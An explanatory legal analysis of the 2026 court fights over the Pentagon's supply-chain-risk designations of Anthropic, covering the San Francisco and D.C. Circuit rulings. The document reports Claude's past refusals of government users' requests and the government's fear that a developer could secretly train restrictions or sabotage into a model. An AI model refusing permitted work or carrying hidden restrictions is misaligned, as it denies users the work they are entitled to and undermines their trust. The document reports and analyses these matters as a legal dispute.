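Anthropic had refused the "any lawful use" term well before any designation. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (15 February 2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to accept "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic had not agreed. A senior official complained that Anthropic's two limits left a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate over individual uses. The official said the Pentagon might end the partnership.

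The term mattered most for classified work. A source told Axios (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026) that it was hardly relevant on unclassified systems, where people would mostly use AI to make slides more quickly. OpenAI said at the time that it would need a new or modified agreement before moving into classified work. So the Pentagon was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for the same permission, and OpenAI signed less than two weeks later.

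Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits was enough to keep it off the May list, while the risk designation alone probably was not. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so even without the designation, Anthropic would have been left out unless he made an exception. If Anthropic had given up both limits in April, Hegseth would still have had to lift the designation, but he would probably have been willing to. The New York Times reported that defence officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, which suggests that they wanted the company back.

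Warren objected to the officials' hope, saying that the Pentagon appeared to be using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic. Buyers often do this, and it is far milder than a supply-chain-risk designation. Her stronger objection is to the term permitting every lawful use. She wrote that it leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians, because the Pentagon already buys large sets of data about Americans and no law forbids it to use lethal autonomous weapons.

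### Distrust as another explanation

The Pentagon's leaders may also no longer have wanted to work with Anthropic on any terms. Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" in testimony to Congress. At a conference later in May, Michael said of Anthropic, "They're not going to be a vendor to the Department of War", with no condition attached in MeriTalk's quotation. His remark is hard to reconcile with the hope that Anthropic would change its mind, unless officials disagreed or Michael was still bargaining.

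At the same event, Michael gave a reason that better fits the term Anthropic refused. He said the whole industry accepts that it must serve the department "in the same way, except for one". The eight companies with agreements are not the whole industry, and his claim that they all serve in the same way is difficult to check. If the New York Times's sources are right, some obtained safeguards that others may not have.

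Those safeguards are the best evidence for the view that distrust kept Anthropic out. If the Pentagon gave another company a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, even where the law allows them, then the content of Anthropic's limits was not the reason for its absence. Personal hostility, or a wish to make an example of Anthropic, would be more likely. If the other companies got only promises to follow existing rules, that supports Michael's account that they accepted the Pentagon's condition and Anthropic did not. OpenAI's published clause on weapons only promises to follow existing rules, while its March clause on bought data comes closer to what Anthropic wanted. The available texts therefore support Michael's account on weapons but leave the question open on surveillance.

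### What the designation added

The Pentagon did not need a designation to leave Anthropic off the list. It may choose its suppliers, and a company that will not accept its terms has no right to a contract, as Amodei had accepted in February. The Pentagon could have announced the same eight names even if both courts had struck down both designations before May. Anthropic's absence is therefore not evidence that it was a security risk.

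The section 4713 designation mattered more for Claude's original route into the military, through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Amazon was on the May list, and its cloud could in principle have kept providing Claude for Palantir's military software. The designation prevented this by barring contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work.

The Pentagon had a less drastic way to close it. Hegseth's January order covered any contract through which the department obtains AI services, which would include a contract with Palantir for software that contains Claude. When such a contract came up for renewal, the Pentagon could have insisted on the "any lawful use" term. Palantir would then have had to persuade Anthropic to accept it or rebuild the software around a different model. That would have taken longer than a designation, but Palantir could have kept using Claude in work for its other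 customers, and nobody would have had to call Anthropic a threat to national security.

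## The San Francisco lawsuit and the ruling against the Pentagon

In the lawsuit it filed in San Francisco on 9 March 2026, Anthropic asked Judge Rita Lin to undo three measures: Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. It had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately, because Congress sends those cases to the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic accepted in the San Francisco lawsuit that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and it did not ask any court to make the Pentagon buy Claude.

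On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures while the case continued. On 27 August, she gave final judgment for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

### The preliminary injunction of 26 March

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. The side asking for it must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the order would be fair to both sides and good for the public.

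Anthropic had asked for an even faster emergency order, but Lin gave the government a week to respond and held a hearing on 24 March. Her opinion, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, quotes some damaging answers from the government's lawyer at that hearing. He agreed that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." He also said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the Pentagon's consent, and that the Pentagon was still auditing them to find out.

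Two days later Lin, a Biden appointee, issued a 43-page ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). She thought Anthropic would probably win its claims on free speech, its right to a hearing and procurement law, and found that it was already suffering harm. Three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed just before signing, and the government did not dispute that Anthropic could never recover such losses from it. The government warned that a hostile supplier might sabotage military systems. Lin replied that her order would not require the government to keep Claude on those systems, so it could remove that risk itself.

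The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's post, and barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. It restored the situation as it stood on the morning of 27 February. The government could still do anything it could lawfully have done that day, including replacing Claude. Anthropic had to post a bond in case the order later proved wrong, but Lin set it at only $100 because the order did not require the government to spend anything.

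Michael called the ruling a "disgrace" that would disrupt Hegseth's "full ability to conduct military operations with the partners it chooses", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). But the order left the Pentagon free to choose its partners. Lin had delayed it for a week to let the government ask an appeals court for an emergency stay, but the government never did.

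### The move to a final judgment

A court gives summary judgment when the two sides do not really disagree about any fact that could change the result. The judge then applies the law to the facts on paper, without a trial. In August, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic had won, having considered in March whether it probably would.

In April the government asked Lin to pause the case during its appeal and the Washington litigation. She refused, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). In June both sides asked for summary judgment, and 149 former judges joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), written for Lawfare, reports that Lin opened the 30 July hearing by remarking that the evidence was much the same as in March and that, if anything, the government's position had got worse.

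Her order of 27 August is 59 pages long. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the claims as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | What it challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech (First Amendment) | All three measures | Won, except against four bodies that had done nothing |
| No notice or chance to respond (Fifth Amendment) | All three measures | Won, with the same exceptions |
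| Breach of section 3252 and of administrative law | Hegseth's post and the designation | Won |
| Sanctions that no law authorised | Agencies' decisions to drop Claude | Won against nine agencies, lost against the rest |
| Breach of the separation of powers | Trump's post | Lost |

### The evidence against a real fear of sabotage

The government's defence depended on officials having honestly come to fear sabotage. Lin thought their own conduct made this hard to believe.

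The earliest supply-chain concern about Anthropic in the Pentagon's file is Michael's memorandum of 2 March, written after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael blamed the risk on Anthropic's behaviour during the contract talks, so the Pentagon could argue that the risk was new. But Lin found nothing in months of emails to suggest that Michael distrusted the company. The government's lawyers pointed to one message that mentioned trust, but in it Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

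Lin thought neither Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act nor Michael's "very close" email of 4 March made sense if officials believed Anthropic might poison its software. She said the same of the government's later talks with the company about its new model, Mythos.

The government had stopped defending Michael's warning about a shutdown during a battle, and it had offered no evidence against Anthropic's sworn statements that the company could not access a deployed model. Lin also relied on this silence, which she treated as a concession that the warning was unfounded.

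All this is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not expect Anthropic to switch Claude off mid-operation. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon did not fear that Anthropic might secretly alter its next model, which was the concern the government relied on by the summer. An official could have had that fear and still hoped that a signed contract would improve relations. But the government had to show that it acted on this fear in March, and Michael's memorandum had focused on the danger of a shutdown.

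### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say, even through a business decision. A company that claims retaliation must prove that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Even then, the government can win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

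The government argued that Anthropic had not engaged in protected speech, because it had only taken a position in contract talks. Lin disagreed because Amodei had written and spoken publicly about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and weapons, which she considered a matter of great public concern. She cited *Janus*, the Supreme Court's 2018 decision about public-sector unions, to support her view that contract negotiations can raise such matters too.

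The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. Lin mostly quoted the government's own officials as evidence of its motives. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". In his memorandum, Michael had listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons for calling it a threat. Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before his department began the formal process. Lin thought this made little sense unless he wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

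The government's best reply was that Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" term, rather than its public statements, had caused the measures. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only after the refusal. Its lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same result.

Lin answered that Anthropic's refusal to drop the two limits could not explain such a sudden loss of trust, because the limits had applied from the start, while the Pentagon praised the company and gave it a security clearance. She also noted a recent filing in which government lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as an admission that signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

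That last inference is doubtful, because the refusal itself seems to have mattered a great deal. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February, two days before Amodei published his refusal, that it would face the designation if it did not accept his terms. He was already threatening to cut the company off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. In March the government's lawyers argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the terms.

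But the government had to prove that it *would* have gone just as far against a company that refused quietly, not merely that it *could* have. The dispute had been in the newspapers since January, and both Hegseth and Michael complained about publicity when they explained their actions, so Lin had good reason to find that the government had not proved this.

The government also asked for the more lenient test from *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a teacher. Under that test, the government may restrict its employees' speech if its need to run an effective service outweighs their right to speak, and courts have extended this to contractors. Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had gone beyond what an employer does, such as ending a contract. Hegseth had told private companies to stop dealing with each other, and both he and Trump had publicly denounced Anthropic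 as a warning to others.

She added that the government would lose under *Pickering* too, because it had shown no security need for measures this broad. Trump's ban covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's covered business unrelated to the military. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether it could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. He was, in her words, "reticent to offer" a yes or no, but she wrote in the order that the law had already settled the question.

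Lin also had to address a 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court had rejected a retaliation claim by a federal workers' union even though hostile remarks accompanied the executive order at issue. Lin noted that those remarks were in a separate sheet of talking points and that the order itself had a legitimate basis in national security. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the measures themselves.

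### No chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires "due process" before the federal government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts usually decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much that risk would fall with better procedures, and the burden those procedures would place on the government.

Anthropic first had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Damage to reputation is not enough by itself, but it can be when combined with the loss of a legal right. The Supreme Court applied this idea in 1971 to a Wisconsin law under which officials posted the names of heavy drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. Lin found the same combination in Anthropic's case because the government had publicly labelled the company a danger to the country and taken away its right to compete for federal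 work.

On 18 August the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, a chance to respond before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Lin saw no principled reason to treat a section 3252 designation differently.

The Pentagon's main worry came from a mistake about how Claude works. Anthropic could have corrected it with a short explanation if it had had a chance to respond.

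The government answered that Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, or go to court, after the designation. A chance to object afterward can be enough in an emergency. For example, officials who plan to freeze a terrorist group's bank account cannot warn the group first, because it would move the money. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and it controlled when any new model would go into service. The government's lawyers also pointed out that section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose. Lin replied that they had filed the whole record on the public docket, so secrecy could not have been the reason for not notifying Anthropic.

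This part of the ruling is probably easier to defend than the part on speech, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. It would also have helped Anthropic less as the only ground, because the Pentagon could have sent the company its reasons, waited for a reply and then designated it again.

### Breach of section 3252 and of administrative law

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel an agency's decision if the agency had no power to make it, skipped a required step or acted without good reasons. Courts are supposed to defer to agencies and may not cancel a decision just because they would have chosen differently.

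The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, but argued that Lin could not review it because an announcement without legal force was not a final decision. Lin replied that this would defeat the purpose of the act, because courts could never stop the most clearly unlawful decisions if an agency's lack of authority put them beyond review.

The harder question about the designation was whether Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. Lin held that the section covers only covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not Anthropic's open insistence on its two limits. The government also argued that a company so hostile might later turn to sabotage, but Lin found no evidence for this. Many suppliers could put something harmful into a software update, and Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal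 in public.

The judge left open whether an American company can be an "adversary" under section 3252. In March she had assumed for the sake of argument that one could. The Pentagon could therefore still use the law against a domestic supplier if it had real evidence that the supplier was planning sabotage.

Lin also held that the Pentagon had broken the rules by giving Congress no discussion of milder measures and by letting Michael write the risk assessment. The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision anyway. Lin disagreed because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind, and nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation.

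Finally, Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably not the real ones. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which officials had favoured an outcome before the formal review began, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision, compared with two working days here. Lin relied instead on a 2019 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation did not match the evidence.

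Courts usually decide such claims using only the documents in the agency's file, and the "very close" email was not in it. Lin admitted the email as evidence of bad faith but wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. A higher court could therefore disagree with her about the email and still uphold the ruling.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic had also argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, holding that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. Anthropic mentioned several procurement laws that Trump's post might have violated. But the Supreme Court has since held that a president who exceeds the powers in a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump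 clearly lacked any constitutional power to give the order.

The loss made little practical difference to Anthropic, because Lin had already found that Trump's post was retaliation for speech and had denied the company due process, but it could matter to other companies. If a president told every agency to drop a supplier for reasons unrelated to speech, the supplier could not use this ruling to show that the president had exceeded his powers.

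A separate part of the Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to impose sanctions that no law authorises. The agencies Anthropic sued said they had been doing "internal IT housekeeping", but many had said at the time that they were carrying out Trump's post. Lin ruled against nine of them, including the Pentagon. She ruled for five, among them NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because Anthropic had not shown that their decisions were final. Anthropic accepted that four others, including the Federal Reserve Board, had taken no part.

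### What the judgment requires

In a separate order, Lin declared the measures unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing the two posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She also cancelled Hegseth's commercial ban, the section 3252 designation and the other agencies' decisions carrying out Trump's post.

The government had asked Lin to send the designation back for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done for Hesai. She refused because the Pentagon had made only procedural errors in Hesai's case, whereas it had no legal basis for designating Anthropic. She also refused to delay the new order by a week. The government had been following the March injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from it.

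The judgment does not entitle Anthropic to any government contract. An Army office that wants a supplier that allows every lawful use can let its Claude contract expire and sign with Google. The State Department can drop Claude because another model is cheaper, but not because Trump told it to in his post. The judgment also bars Hegseth from threatening to take military work away from an aircraft maker because its accountants use Claude.

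The judgment did not affect the section 4713 designation, which still kept Claude out of work on Pentagon contracts. Lin returned the section 3252 designation to the Pentagon, which may try again if it can do so lawfully. Parloff reports that the government's lawyer expected the department to fix any defects and reach the same decision, while Anthropic's lawyer said there was no lawful way to do so. Since Lin found no evidence of planned sabotage, better paperwork alone would probably not make a new designation lawful.

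### The case for the Pentagon's doubts

The most serious criticism of the ruling, which government lawyer James Harlow made in July, is that Lin demanded too much evidence of a danger that is very hard to detect. The army can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specifications, but nobody can inspect a large AI model this way. The Pentagon also needs new models regularly, and each one gives the developer another chance to secretly add a restriction.

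Harlow cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of what could go wrong during a battle. He also argued that a company's public statements may be evidence of its intentions, even if the government may not punish it for making them. On this view, officials responsible for soldiers' safety should not have to wait for proof.

Much of this is right. A commander who doubts whether a model will follow instructions has a real problem, even if the doubt later proves unfounded. Lin did not deny this, but answered that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and that Anthropic had offered to help it do so. A department that distrusts a supplier can buy from someone else without declaring the supplier a potential saboteur, and it certainly does not need to stop other customers from dealing with that supplier.

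She also noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a hidden restriction. They might, but the Pentagon knows its own tests better than anyone and had five months to explain their weaknesses to the court.

Lin's answer is less convincing about subcontractors. The Pentagon said ordinary purchasing rules could not deal with them properly, and Lin cited a rule that bars contractors from hiring companies the government has suspended or excluded. To use that rule, the Pentagon would first have had to begin suspension or exclusion proceedings against Anthropic. The rule also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude. Still, courts generally judge a decision by the reasons officials gave when they made it, and Michael had not given this argument about subcontractors.

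The government may have had better evidence than it showed. When Lin wanted to know what the Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's role in a military operation, Harlow said the details were not suitable for the public record. He insisted that the question was about whether the use was proper, not whether Claude could do the job, and that the contractor who heard it had been worried too. If so, the question is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders wanted a say in how the military used their product. But courts can examine sensitive evidence in private, and Lin could not give much weight to a conversation that the government would not describe.

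Her reading of section 3252 still leaves the Pentagon some protection. If a developer secretly trained a model to refuse lawful orders, the Pentagon could argue that this was subversion under the law. To make that argument against Anthropic, it would need some sign that the company had done this or was planning to, whereas Anthropic had openly said what it would not allow.

### The government's appeal

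The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported, but only against the preliminary injunction. Three weeks later it asked the court to pause the appeal until the Washington case was over, since the two raised similar issues. Anthropic agreed, and the Ninth Circuit granted the pause on 27 April. The court gave the government 21 days after the end of the Washington case to file a motion on what should happen next.

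On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. The Ninth Circuit appeal was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That appeal now has little practical importance, because the preliminary injunction was only meant to last until Lin decided the case.

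To overturn the August judgment, the government would need to appeal against it as well. Whitford (2026), in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word*, wrote the day after the ruling that appeals were possible and the dispute was "far from resolved". Federal rules gave the government 60 days to appeal, until 26 October. The Clearinghouse's summary of the case, dated a week before that deadline, mentions no such appeal.

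## The Washington lawsuit and the ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March 2026, the same day it sued in San Francisco. Three judges reviewed the Pentagon's written record without a prior ruling from a trial judge. The case concerned only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own purchases and its contractors' work for it. Unlike Lin's case, it did not cover Trump's post or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On 25 September the judges upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one.

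### The refusal of a stay on 8 April

Two days after filing, Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation until the case was over. The test for such a stay is similar to the one for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was banning contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the stay on 8 April. They decided the motion on the balance of harms alone and took no view on who would probably win. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which they had found little precedent.

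The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government even if it won. But they regarded the harm as financial, since Anthropic had not shown that the designation was stopping it from speaking. They also cited Amodei's own statements against the company. In March he had publicly assured customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected, and he had told employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app was second in the App Store. The judges weighed Anthropic's harm against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

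The judges were less convincing about the effect of a stay. They wrote that it would make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor", but a stay would only have suspended the designation. The Pentagon had already cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and could have kept refusing to buy from it. Lin had made the same point about her March injunction. The judges' worry made more sense for contractors, because without the designation the Pentagon would have had to get Claude out of other companies' products one contract at a time.

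The judges did agree to hear the case quickly, and they told both sides to answer three questions. The first was whether the court had power to hear the petition, since the law lets it review only "covered procurement actions". The second was whether the Pentagon had taken any such action, and the third was whether Anthropic could affect how its models work, before or after delivery. Much of the September ruling depends on the answer to the third question.

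### The argument of 19 May and the second petition

In its brief, the government asked the judges to trust Hegseth's prediction of the danger. Its lawyers wrote that his concerns came from Anthropic's behaviour "over several months" and from the government's experience with Claude, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. They argued that judicial deference "is at its apex" for predictions about national security.

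At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that Hegseth had to look for milder measures first. Dunbar said the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *Lawfare No Bull* that the judges also asked about their power to review the designation and the difficulty of giving a fixed ruling on such a fast-changing technology.

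Henderson was openly sceptical of the Pentagon. She said that "for the life of me" she could not see any evidence of malice, and she asked Dunbar whether she had missed evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor. Dunbar said there was none. Yet Henderson was not known for ruling against the executive. Law & Crime reported that Henderson, a Bush appointee, had been the only judge on another panel to warm to the government's arguments. It described Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, as reliably deferential to the executive branch.

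Two days after the argument, the judges ordered more briefs. On 3 June, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation. Anthropic told the court the next day, and by 18 June it had asked the judges to combine its original case with a second petition, No. 26-1162. The timing strongly suggests that this petition challenged Hegseth's refusal. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the judges combined the two on 24 June and ordered a third round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

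The second petition let Anthropic challenge the whole process, including how it ended. But Hegseth's refusal also helped the Pentagon, because by September the department could say that Anthropic had received a hearing, although late.

### Why "manipulate" covers open restrictions

Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined it. They first had to decide whether a supplier that openly restricts its product can be a supply-chain risk under section 4713.

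The definition has two parts. The risk must be that someone will do something to a product's design or operation, and that this will interfere with how the product works. Congress listed specific acts in each part, including sabotage in the first and denying a product's function to its user in the second, and then added "otherwise manipulate" to each list.

Katsas gave the key words their dictionary meanings. To manipulate something is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny something is "to decline to grant or allow" it. The definitions appear in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

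Claude fits those meanings easily. Anthropic controls the model's design when it trains Claude to decline a task, and it denies users that function when Claude refuses their requests for it. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The definition also applies to "any person", which answered Anthropic's argument that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, not a loyal American company.

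The text supports this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, introducing an unwanted function, which suggests that the others do not require malice. A person can extract data without ill will. There is also a practical argument in the only outside brief that supported the government, which the America First Policy Institute summarises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage it.

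But this reading covers almost every AI model, since Anthropic's competitors also train theirs to decline some requests. The other findings the law requires would still give those companies some protection. However, judges are reluctant to second-guess such findings, so in practice a supplier's protection would depend largely on the official making them.

### The evidence the majority found ample

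The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. It relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, Claude's past refusals of requests from government users, and the dispute about the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended". He also said that courts owe the executive more deference when a decision involves a national security assessment.

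Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door into Claude and no remote "kill switch". Katsas did not dispute this, but answered that Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion.

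This is a good answer to the kill-switch argument. A military that wants up-to-date AI has to keep taking new models from its supplier, and the supplier could change how the model behaves each time. The Pentagon's tests might catch such a change, but Katsas could reply that it is enough under the law that someone "may" manipulate a product, and that Hegseth did not have to rely on the tests.

The past refusals are weaker evidence than they seem because the best-documented ones, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

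Press reports that Anthropic itself put into the record in the Washington case said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's role in the capture of Maduro. Those reports were worse for Anthropic than its public statements, which suggested that the episode had been a misunderstanding. If the reports are right, the Pentagon had some reason to wonder how Anthropic would react to the next raid.

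The episode is still weak evidence about whether Claude would work, because the disagreement was over the usage policy, which has no effect on a deployed model. Disapproval by Anthropic's executives could have affected only a future version, so Katsas's conclusion depends heavily on his argument about updates.

Katsas also accepted that nothing milder would have worked. He wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. This answers Dunbar's suggestion that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, which would have left the model inside Palantir's software and other companies' products. It is a less complete answer to the option of writing the "any lawful use" term into those companies' contracts as they came up for renewal. The Pentagon was also willing to exempt critical work for which Claude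 had no substitute, so the break was not entirely clean.

### Why notice after the fact was enough

Anthropic argued that nothing had been urgent enough to justify skipping the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires.

The majority held that this made no difference. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected the reply on 3 June. Katsas reasoned that even if Hegseth should have listened first, the mistake was what courts call a harmless error, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost, and could no longer show that the missing step had harmed it.

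This makes some sense, because if the judges had cancelled the designation over the missed step, Hegseth could have sent a new notice, waited for Anthropic's reply and signed the same document again.

But the reasoning weakens a protection that Congress wrote into the law. An official who has publicly called a decision "final" is less likely to change his mind than one who has yet to decide. If a later refusal always cured the error, an agency could exclude a supplier without warning, reject its objections afterward and face no penalty, while the supplier lost months of business.

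Anthropic's constitutional claim also failed. The majority held that the Pentagon's need to move quickly allowed it to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it later. Lin had rejected the same argument in August because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months.

### Why the free-speech claim failed

Katsas agreed with much of Anthropic's First Amendment argument. He wrote that the Constitution "squarely protects" the company's advocacy about the safe use of AI, and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if the advocacy had caused it. But he held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and that this refusal was separate from its speech.

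In the passage that Reason reprints, his main evidence was the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. The Pentagon kept negotiating when Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only after the talks failed.

Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a good basis for judging whether an executive action is lawful. He also thought that the post, despite its "flourishes", was about the contract. Hegseth used it to complain about how Anthropic did business, demand access for every lawful purpose and object to a "veto power" over military operations.

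The timeline is strong evidence that the refusal was necessary for the exclusion. If Anthropic had signed on 26 February, Hegseth would almost certainly not have excluded it the next day, regardless of Amodei's essays.

It is weaker evidence that the refusal was the only reason. Amodei refused in a published statement that also explained why he thought the Pentagon was wrong, so Hegseth received the refusal and the public criticism together. The refusal readily explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but it doesn't explain as well why a contractor's programmers could not use Claude to write code.

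### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have cancelled the designation because she thought section 4713 did not authorise it. She therefore did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated against speech, and gave no opinion on it.

Henderson used the same rules of interpretation as the majority but reached the opposite result. A general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the specific words before it. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it means acts of the same kind, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

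She found support in the law's history, which she read as showing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026) argues similarly in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in Lawfare, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Frazier concedes that such history does not settle what a law means. Katsas's side can also say that Congress chose to write "any person", whatever it was worried about in 2018.

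Henderson concluded that Anthropic was plainly not a supply-chain risk, because it had told the Pentagon what it would not allow and had not acted deceptively. She wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. In its summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic *did* fall within the definition. This is the opposite of her view, probably because someone left out the word "not".

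She also objected to how little the majority's definition required. Under it, she wrote, a supplier that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Once the two sides disagreed over terms, the Pentagon would not have to prove anything more about the danger. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

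Her reading also has a drawback, because it excludes dangers that a developer discloses. Suppose a developer announced that its next model, already due to go into a contractor's targeting software, would refuse to help with any air strike. Section 4713 would not apply because the developer had deceived nobody, even though the danger to an operation would be obvious. The Pentagon would have to rely on its ordinary power to reject the contractor's product. That would usually be enough, since the Pentagon can plan for a restriction it knows about.

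### Two courts on the same facts

Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, relying on the same memorandum. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind them "slim" in the opening paragraph of her August order. A month later, Katsas and Rao called the Pentagon's support "ample".

| Issue | Lin in San Francisco | Katsas and Rao in Washington | Main reason for the difference |
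|---|---|---|---|
| Can open restrictions be a supply-chain risk? | No, only covert hostile acts | Yes, whatever the motive | The statutes |
| Was there enough evidence of danger? | No sign that Anthropic planned sabotage | Trained restrictions, past refusals and the operation dispute sufficed | The statutes, then the reading of the record |
| Was a hearing afterwards enough? | No, because there was no emergency | Yes, because the Pentagon had to act quickly | The reading of the record |
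| Did Anthropic's speech cause the measures? | Yes | No, its refusal of a contract term did | The reading of the record, and who had to prove what |

The difference between the rulings comes largely from the statutes. "Manipulate" in section 4713 is a broader word than "subvert" in section 3252, so the courts could both be right about the law they applied. The majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

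Even so, the two courts could have reached the same result under the statutes' wording. Henderson read section 4713 much as Lin had read section 3252, and her reading would have produced that result.

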